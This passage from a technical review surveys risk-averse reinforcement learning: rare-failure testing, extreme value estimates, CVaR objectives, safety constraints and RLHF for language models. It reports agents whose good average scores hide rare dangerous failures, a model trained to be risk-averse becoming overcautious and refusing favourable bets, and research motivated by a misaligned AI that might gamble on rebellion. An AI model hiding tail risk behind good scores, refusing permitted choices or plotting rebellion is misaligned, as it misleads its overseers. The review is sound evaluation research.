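Paul, Osborne and Whiteson (2018) come closer to a direct test in *Fingerprint Policy Optimisation for Robust Reinforcement Learning* by tracking the true expected return of agents whose training contains few of the events that matter most. In their version of the Ant task, a four-legged robot that runs at a speed above 2 has a 5% chance of damage, which brings a large penalty and ends the episode. To calculate the true expected return, they run the policy with and without the damage and weight the results by their known probabilities, so they don't have to wait for rare events.

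A standard TRPO agent, trained to maximize expected return, improved for about 750 updates. Its true expected return then fell sharply because it had learned to run at speeds above 2. The same happened to EPOpt, which trains on the worst episodes of each batch to improve CVaR.

FPO, the method Paul and colleagues propose, changes how often damage occurs in training. Before each update, it picks the frequency it predicts will most improve the true expected return. It settled at around 50%, ten times the real rate, and learned a much better policy. Agents trained at a fixed frequency between 30% and 70% eventually did equally well but learned more slowly at first. None of these agents corrected for the oversampling, so they trained as if damage were much more likely than it is. An adversary that multiplies probabilities by ten, as in the definition of CVaR at α = 0.1, would have a similar effect.

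Paul and colleagues conclude that the standard agent encountered damage too rarely to learn from it. This is plausible but incomplete, because a batch of 100 fast episodes would contain about five cases of damage. They also tried including both outcomes in every update, weighted by their true probabilities, and that agent still did worse than FPO. The agent apparently needed a stronger signal from damage than its presence in every batch provided.

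This is probably the closest these experiments come to measuring drift. The robot's tail exposure must have increased when it began to exceed a speed of 2, since slower running carried no risk of damage. However, the learning curves show true expected return, not the batch averages the agent trained on, so it is unclear whether those averages kept rising as the true return fell.

Undersampling can also make an agent too cautious. In the Half Cheetah task from the same paper, the target speed is normally 2, but in 2% of episodes it is 4, and reaching it earns a large bonus. The standard agent ignored the bonus and earned a much lower return than FPO. Neglecting rare outcomes makes an agent more dangerous only where ordinary rewards lead it toward the danger, as they do for the Ant.

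### Failures that random tests miss

Uesato and colleagues measured how hard it is for testers to find rare failures. They tested a car that drives along randomly generated tracks and fails if it hits a wall, and a humanoid robot that starts in a random standing pose and fails if it falls. Agents in both tasks received a large penalty for failing during training, so their training objective accounted for failures. The table gives the median number of episodes needed to find one failure, over five agents per task.

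| How the tester chose starting conditions | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| With a learned failure predictor | 5 | 33 |

The humanoid agents trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes. Random testing would need about 330,000 episodes for a 95% chance of finding even one failure in the median agent, so a test as long as training could find nothing. Random search took an average of 77 hours of computing time, compared with 6 minutes for the predictor plus 70 minutes to train it.

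The final agent fails too rarely to provide enough examples for training a failure predictor. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained the predictor on records of earlier versions of the agent, which failed far more often. For each humanoid test, the predictor rated 10,000 random poses, and the tester ran the agent only from the one rated most dangerous. This works if the final agent fails in roughly the same situations as the earlier versions, an assumption that held well enough in both tasks. However, one humanoid agent still fell from some starting poses even though it no longer fell from any of the recorded ones that had caused falls in training.

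Finding a failure does not reveal how often failures happen. To estimate that, the tester picks dangerous starts more often and gives each resulting failure less weight. If $f(x)$ is the predicted chance of failure from start $x$, the tester accepts a random start with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$ and estimates the failure rate as

$$\hat p = \frac{Z}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{c_i}{\sqrt{f(x_i)}} ,$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if episode $i$ fails and 0 otherwise, and $Z$ is the average of $\sqrt{f}$ over ordinary starts. The estimate is correct on average even when the predictions are poor, provided that $f$ is above zero wherever the agent can fail. For the humanoid, this took 15,000 episodes to get within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time, while random testing took 510,000. If the predictor badly underrates some kind of failure, though, a limited test will usually miss it and give a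 rate that is too low.

Later work uses similar ideas without using weaker versions of the agent. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) treats the environment as an adversary that learns to produce rare events, and reports using orders of magnitude fewer samples than its baselines. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) adapts reinforcement learning methods for the same purpose.

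Choosing between agents is also hard when tests miss their failures. Uesato and colleagues tried to find the most reliable of 50 versions of a humanoid agent, saved at regular intervals during training. After 500,000 random test episodes, 36 of the 50 had never failed, so the results could not be used to rank those 36. If the episodes were split evenly, with 10,000 for each version, a version that fails once in 10,000 episodes on average would have a 37% chance of showing no failures. Predictor-based testing soon exposed failures in the weak versions, and the agent selected with it was more than three times as reliable as the one selected with random testing.

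The 36 humanoid agents tied in random testing, so choosing among them at random did not screen out the unreliable ones, but it did not favor them either. In the A/B example, by contrast, a sample with no catastrophes ranked the risky policies above the safe one, because taking the risk raised their scores.

To check the rankings, Uesato and colleagues ran another 160,000 episodes with each of the 50 versions. Reliability did not improve steadily during training, and the last version was not the most reliable. They note that average return usually improves fairly steadily in reinforcement learning, and argue that failures were too rare during training for the agent to learn to reduce them further. Some of the variation among the best versions may be noise, since an agent that fails once in 110,000 episodes has a 23% chance of completing 160,000 without failing. Even if the variation is real,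 a failure rate that goes up and down is weaker evidence of drift than one that rises as the score improves.

### Extrapolating to losses beyond the sample

Extreme value theory estimates rare losses without having to produce them. For a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold $u$ approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution. Its scale $\sigma$ describes how large the excesses are, and its shape $\xi$ how heavy the tail is. If a fraction $p_u$ of losses exceeds $u$, and $p_u$ is larger than α, then

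$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \approx u + \frac{\sigma}{1-\xi}\left(1 + \frac{(p_u/\alpha)^{\xi} - 1}{\xi}\right) .$$

Suppose 100 of 2,000 episodes have losses above 50, and the fit gives $\sigma = 10$ and $\xi = 0.4$. At α = 0.002, the CVaR is about 176. The estimate uses 100 losses, whereas a direct average would use four. But it depends heavily on the shape parameter $\xi$. With $\xi = 0.2$ the result would be 119, and with $\xi = 0.6$ it would be 321.

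Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, trained policies with this estimate. In a test with 2,000 losses per update and α = 0.002, their method approached the best policy faster than direct averaging, especially when the tail was heavy. But the losses followed a generalized Pareto distribution exactly, so the test could not show how the method performs when that assumption fails. In a second test, the agent chose how much of an option's risk to hedge, at α = 0.001. The direct estimate used only one of the 1,000 simulated price paths. The new method's errors were clearly smaller, but neither method converged to the true optimum.

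That approach works only for policies with a few parameters. Pérez Mendoza and Godin extended it to neural networks and tested it on an option that pays off only if a stock rises from 100 to above 140 within 63 trading days. That usually takes a sudden price jump, which occurs in about 2.5% of such periods. They trained one policy on the direct estimate of CVaR at α = 0.001 and another on the extrapolated estimate. In ordinary tests, both had the same mean hedging error of −1.31 (a positive error is a loss). In the 0.1% of market scenarios with the largest option payoffs, the mean error was 17.5 for the policy trained on the direct estimate and 10.0 for the one trained on the extrapolated estimate. These scenarios are so rare that the difference changes the overall mean by less than 0.01.

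This gap persisted when the training set grew from 50,000 to 400,000 price paths and the direct estimate used 400 losses instead of 50, so a lack of extreme observations may not explain it. The method also caps $\xi$ just below 0.5, so it would tend to underestimate heavier tails.

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, applied extreme value theory to limits on cost. Their agents must keep the mean cost plus an extrapolated tail term under 25. They found that extreme costs became rarer as training progressed, which made the fit unstable, so they reused costs from earlier policies. On Safety-Gymnasium tasks, the agents stayed within the limit and earned returns comparable to CPO's. But the learning curves show only average cost, so it is unclear whether the method reduced tail costs more than a lower limit on average cost would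 have. The same is true of some of the CVaR limits in Safety Gym. *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (2023) had applied the theory to the return distributions that risk-averse agents learn.

All of these methods fail when, as with action B, moderate losses carry no information about extreme ones. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, study this problem in forecasts of a system's worst failures. The method they use, from *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), gives each test input a risk score, fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends the line to rarer inputs. If the test lacks a dangerous kind of input, the line describes only the other kinds, and the forecast can be much too low. No other forecasting method could do better if the common inputs carry no information about the rare one. The problem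 also occurs with real data, as the forecast underestimated the worst case on toxic prompts written by users for all eleven language models they tested.

In Schwarzer and Niekum's reinforcement-learning experiment, an agent moves through a grid to a goal, and about 0.15% of layouts contain many traps. The risk score is the agent's regret, which is how far its return falls short of the best possible. A test of 96 layouts has an 87% chance of including none of these rare layouts, while 1,920 layouts in deployment have a 94% chance of including at least one. Schwarzer and Niekum then continued training the agent on large sets of layouts that included the rare ones. Training it to make the forecast accurate reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14 and the worst regret by a factor of 3.5. Ordinary training to maximize expected return on the same layouts reduced them by factors of 15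 and 2.6.

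## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In nearly all of these benchmarks, agents trained to maximize expected return did things that the designers had marked as unsafe or risky. The cases differ much more in their answers to six questions. The answer to all six would be yes for an agent that knowingly moved toward rare, severe losses hidden by a good score.

In the table, an event is rare if it happens in at most 5% of episodes, and costly if one occurrence can outweigh the rest of an ordinary episode. Tail exposure is tracked if a study measured it at several points in training to see how it changed alongside the score. A danger is hidden if the people scoring the agent would probably miss it with their usual score or tests.

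| Case | Penalty in the objective | Rare event | Costly event | Risky choice better on average | Tail exposure tracked | Danger hidden from the scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym, agents never told about the cost | No | No | No | Often, on reward alone | No | No |
| Safety Gym, limit on average cost | Yes | No | No | Sometimes | In one study | Partly |
| Guarded Maze | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
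| Risky PointMass | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Risky Ant | Yes | No | No | About even | No | No |
| Running robots with damage penalties | Yes | No | No | Rarely | No | No |
| Rare emergency braking | Yes | Yes | Probably | Unclear | No | In small tests |
| Sudden server load | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | In small tests |
| Missing catastrophes, fast ant | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Mean only | No |
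| Missing catastrophes, humanoid | Yes | Yes | Yes | No known gain | Yes | Yes |

No case passes all six tests. The server task passes four, but the study did not check whether the tail changed during training, and a test of 100 simulated hours has a 75% chance of including a surge.

The humanoid case meets five of the criteria. Random tests missed the robot's falls, and the failure rates of its 50 saved versions record its exposure to rare failures. But the robot gains nothing by falling, so it has no gamble to accept, and its failure rate fluctuated instead of rising with its score.

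An agent has to experience a loss many times to learn that the risk is worth taking, so a tester who runs as many episodes will see the loss too. A tester who has far less data than the agent can miss it. The server agent encountered at least 140 surges in training, but a tester who runs only 20 simulated hours has a 76% chance of seeing none. If the agent also has too little data, it can still take the risk, but through error or luck.

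### Penalties that the designers chose

Designers usually set penalties, bonuses and limits with a particular result in mind, as with the guard's payments in the Guarded Maze, the 70-point bonus in Lunar Lander and the speed limits in Safety-Gymnasium. The number of benchmarks in which risk-neutral agents take risks therefore partly reflects what the designers wanted to demonstrate, and it can't be used to estimate how often taking risks increases expected return in other settings.

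A designer's intention does not guarantee the result either. Ma and colleagues expected that a risk-neutral agent might cross their risky zone and that a risk-aware one should not, but in Risky PointMass the arithmetic implies that neither should.

There is a good reason, however, to build a trade-off between the mean and the tail into a task. If the safest behavior is also the best on average, perfect risk-neutral and risk-averse agents behave the same way, and any gap between trained agents comes from how well each one learned. This happened in much of the running benchmark. A task that separates the mean from the tail can test the effect of the objective itself. The designer can also calculate in advance where the best choice should change, as at α = 0.8 in the Guarded Maze, and check whether trained agents switch there. The maze results are good evidence that the objective changes behavior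 when the mean and the tail favor different routes.

### Differences besides the objective

An ideal comparison would change only the objective. The two versions of CODAC come closest, and PPO and PPO-Lagrangian are also fairly well matched, since the main difference is the adjustable penalty. In the Guarded Maze, the agent that learned the long route also had a different sampler and a gradual risk schedule. Removing both makes the comparison cleaner, but the risk-averse agent then never reaches the target.

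Even well-matched algorithms may learn from different amounts of data. At α = 0.05, standard CVaR training uses only a twentieth of the episodes that a risk-neutral agent learns from. Greenberg and colleagues prove that sampling directly from the tail would cut the variance of the gradient estimate to at most α times its usual value, if the error in estimating the quantile is negligible. So a risk-averse agent that does badly after the same number of episodes as a risk-neutral one may only have needed more episodes.

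Small numbers of seeds add to the uncertainty. Safety Gym and the first WCSAC study both used three, while PointMass and Ma and colleagues' running tasks used five. If results are normally distributed across seeds, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations on each side of the mean with three seeds and about 1.2 with five. Some of the comparisons of constraints in Safety Gym used only one seed, which gives no information about variation between training runs.

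Researchers also choose settings by looking at results. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their method's settings by running candidate agents in the environment, although offline learning is meant for situations where that is unsafe or impractical. Picking the best of several noisy results makes the chosen setting look better than it is. If ten settings are equally good and their measured scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average.

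These problems matter most for small gaps, such as those in Risky Ant and the running tasks. They are unlikely to explain the large gap in violations in Risky PointMass, especially since a second method gave a similar result.

### Whether a violation is a risk

Researchers also disagree about what safe reinforcement learning should measure. Ray and colleagues write that risk measures on a single return "inappropriately conflate" the task with safety. They argue that in engineering practice, making a system safe means keeping it away from hazards. They also expect separate safety rules to transfer better between tasks, because a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot's task.

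Work on CVaR aims to control the tail of the return. For Greenberg and colleagues, a hazard matters because it produces the agent's worst returns. Ray and colleagues object to measuring safety through the return, but they also accept limits on the CVaR of costs and on the probability of a high cost, so the disagreement is narrower than it sounds.

In the Guarded Maze, an agent that wanders until it has lost 32 points has a return of −32, and so does an agent that reaches the target in six steps but loses 42 points to the guard. No measure on the return can distinguish them. If the guard's penalty were a separate cost, the first agent would be perfectly safe but would fail the task, and the second would complete the task unsafely.

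On the constraint view, a violation breaks a rule, whatever the agent gains or knows. But a violation is weak evidence of risk-taking. A cost-blind agent has no information about the rule, and an average-cost agent that commits 25 violations when its limit is 25 has stayed within the limit. If it exceeds the limit, it has failed to solve its training problem, perhaps because it underestimated the cost.

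Under CVaR, a violation is risky only to the extent that it makes very low returns more likely. By this measure, a robot that drives through a Safety Gym hazard takes no risk, while a driver who follows too closely takes a risk in every episode.

CVaR measures the right quantity for studying rare, severe losses, but only if the reward includes those losses at their true size. A separate cost avoids this requirement, but it is evidence about an agent's attitude to risk only if the agent trains on it. The agents in the first row of the table do not, so their violation counts, which include some of the highest, are not evidence of their attitude to risk.

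Critics say that constraints only move the problem of writing down what people want, because somebody still has to specify the cost. Ray and colleagues reply that agents can learn cost functions from human data, just as they learn rewards.

### Language models and difficult prompts

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict their preferences. Developers then train the language model to produce responses with high predicted reward without differing too much from the original model. Each episode consists of a prompt and its response. The objective is risk-neutral because it is an expected value.

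Safe RLHF adds a second model that scores harm and limits the expected score, so it is the counterpart of an average-cost agent. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that the limit applies to an average because requiring every possible response to stay below it would create a problem that is hard to solve with neural networks. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (2025) criticizes popular methods that train directly on preference pairs as risk-neutral because they consider only the mean.

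Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) made the most direct early comparison in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue the opening of a movie review in a positive tone and, in two other tasks, to continue an online text without being toxic. Ordinary RLHF used every response in each batch of 128. The risk-averse version did the same for 30 updates, then gradually dropped the best responses until only the worst 40% remained for movie reviews or the worst 20% for Wikipedia comments. They adapted this schedule from CeSoR's.

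Both models were tested on the prompts that scored worst before the model added anything, with higher scores being better. On movie reviews, the average score for these prompts was −1.16 with ordinary RLHF and −0.44 with the risk-averse version, a gap of about two standard errors over three seeds. The gaps in the toxicity tasks were smaller but much clearer, with ordinary RLHF scoring 1.69 and 2.56 and the risk-averse version scoring 2.06 and 2.83.

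The tail in this test consists of difficult prompts. For movie reviews, it includes every opening scoring −2.5 or lower, and about 7% of the test openings score below −2.8. A tester could easily find these prompts and see how the model handles them. The results don't show whether a model that usually responds well to a prompt occasionally responds terribly.

These results also don't suggest that ordinary RLHF achieved a higher average by allowing more bad responses. With GPT-J, a larger model, the average score over all movie prompts was 1.01 for ordinary RLHF and 1.24 for the risk-averse version. On the larger toxicity task with GPT-2, the averages were 4.29 and 4.58. Each comparison used one seed. But the risk-averse models were slightly worse at predicting ordinary positive text, which may mean that they had moved further from their starting point. Ordinary RLHF penalizes such movement,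 so it could still have done better on its full objective, which includes that penalty.

Chaudhary and colleagues favor CVaR in the dispute over formalism. They argue that a single reward model is enough if it reflects safety accurately.

### Rare responses to the same prompt

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, define the tail separately for each prompt. Their objective is

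$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(G(x,Y)\big)\Big] ,$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $Y$ is a random response, and $G$ is its reward minus the penalty for moving away from the starting model. In words, take the mean of the worst fraction α of responses to each prompt, then average over prompts.

CVaR calculated prompt by prompt can differ greatly from CVaR calculated on pooled responses. For example, one model might always score 0 on a tenth of its prompts and 10 on the rest, while another scores 0 on a tenth of its responses to every prompt and 10 on the others. Pooling all responses gives both models a CVaR of 0 at α = 0.1. Calculating CVaR for each prompt and then averaging gives the first model 9 and the second 0, because only the second model's scores vary between responses to the same prompt.

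Liu and colleagues mainly wanted to train one model that accepts α as an input, so that users can change how cautious it is without retraining it. For comparison, they also trained separate policies at fixed values of α, using the earlier risk-averse method on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The table shows the policies with the lowest and highest α. They did not train one at α = 1, so the policy at 0.9 is the closest to risk-neutral. The scores come from automatic classifiers, and higher is better.

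| Task | Trained at α = 0.1, CVaR at α = 0.2 | Trained at α = 0.9, CVaR at α = 0.2 | Trained at α = 0.1, CVaR at α = 0.8 | Trained at α = 0.9, CVaR at α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harmful responses | 8.48 | 5.57 | 9.14 | 8.74 |
| Positive movie reviews | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Avoiding toxic text | −0.105 | −0.292 | −0.086 | −0.094 |

On the harm task, the two policies differ by 0.4 points on average across the worst four-fifths of responses, but by 2.9 points across the worst fifth. A developer who looked only at a broad average could easily miss most of that difference. This is the closest these studies come to showing that a language model's average score can hide how bad its worst responses are.

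But the nearly risk-neutral policy was worse on both measures, so there is again no evidence that taking more risk improved the broad measure. The only weak sign of such a gain is in the movie task, where the policy trained at α = 0.9 was 0.10 better on the broad measure and 0.37 worse in the tail. With five seeds, the tail difference is a little over two standard errors, and the gain is well within the noise.

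Some of the smaller differences deserve little weight. For the harm-task policy trained at α = 0.3, the CVaRs at α = 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 are 7.01, 8.72 and 8.90. These would mean that the second-worst fifth of responses averaged 10.4 and the middle fifth 9.3, which is impossible if all three values come from the same set of responses. They may come from separate samples.

The worst fifth of responses is also such a broad tail that a seriously harmful response occurring once in 10,000 attempts would barely change these scores. Liu and colleagues add that automatic scorers are imperfect substitutes for human judgment and that there is no generally accepted way to choose α.

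### Average harm and tail harm

A clearer trade between the average and the tail appears in work on the cost side. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, replaced Safe RLHF's limit on expected harm with a condition on the whole distribution:

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\big(Q_{\text{start}}(q) - Q_\pi(q)\big)_+\, dq \;\ge\; \kappa .$$

Here $Q_{\text{start}}(q)$ and $Q_\pi(q)$ are the $q$-quantiles of cost for the starting model and the trained model, the subscript + sets negative differences to zero, and the weights $w$ set each quantile's importance. Equal weights emphasize the average, and weights on only the top quantiles emphasize the CVaR of costs. Because the condition leaves out quantiles at which the trained model is worse, it guarantees a better tail only if there are no such quantiles or their effect is small.

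Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, was trained using three seeds. According to the same cost model that guided training, 55% of the starting model's responses were safe, compared with 93% after Safe RLHF, 92% with equal weights and 97% with CVaR weights.

Relative to the starting model, the CVaR version's reported reduction in average cost was about 8% smaller than Safe RLHF's, but Safe RLHF achieved only about 60% of the CVaR version's reduction in tail cost. Limiting the average and limiting the tail therefore produced models with different strengths, as in some of the Safety Gym comparisons. The CVaR version also lost some helpfulness, as judged by the reward model.

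The advantage mostly disappeared on HarmBench, a collection of prompts designed to elicit harmful responses. An independent AI judge preferred the CVaR version's response on 28.6% of prompts and Safe RLHF's on 24.9%, and called the rest ties. This difference was smaller than the variation between seeds. The study pools costs over prompts and responses, so the tail of its cost distribution mixes difficult prompts with occasional bad responses to easier ones. Unsafe responses were also common, at 7% for Safe RLHF and 3% for the CVaR version.

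In Schwarzer and Niekum's forecasting experiments, tests do miss dangers. In an example they chose because the error was large, they used 250 toxic prompts to predict the worst case among 2,050 others. They scored each prompt by the probability that the model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, was too low by a factor of about 60. The tail again consists of unusual prompts. The example shows that a small test can miss much of a model's danger, but it doesn't show where the danger came from, because it doesn't compare the model with one trained on another objective.

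### Gambles with stated odds

The closest test of whether a language model will take a worthwhile gamble comes from Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*. Their motive is that a misaligned but risk-averse AI might accept a modest, reliable payment for cooperating instead of gambling on a rebellion. They trained four Qwen and Gemma models to behave like an agent with the utility function

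$$u(x) = -e^{-0.01x} ,$$

where $x$ is an amount in dollars. Such an agent values an even chance of \$100 or nothing at about \$38. It would take a certain \$40 over that bet, but take the bet over a certain \$5.

The models learned from a written description of the target agent, applied to open-ended situations that gave no numerical odds. The test then offered choices with explicit odds. In one, the first option loses \$70,000 with probability 0.14 and otherwise pays \$28,000, while the second loses \$70,000 with probability 0.22 and otherwise pays \$890,000. The first is worth about \$14,000 on average and the second about \$679,000, yet the target agent prefers the first. At these stakes its utility depends almost entirely on the chance of the loss, and the agent values both options at roughly −\$69,800.

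When the question format changed, the best Qwen models made the target choice 90% and 95% of the time on average. Models trained on worked answers or preference pairs in the original format did so 46% to 57% of the time. For Gemma, those simpler methods worked as well or better. The larger Gemma model became too cautious, refusing favorable bets close to the point of indifference.

Training can therefore change how a language model chooses between risky options, even in formats it hasn't practiced. But the question states the odds, and the money is imaginary. A model that picks the long shot here can't have overlooked the loss for lack of data, and a tester can see the danger by reading the question. An experiment closer to the Guarded Maze would have the model learn the odds by repeating a task, with the loss counted in the reward it trains on.
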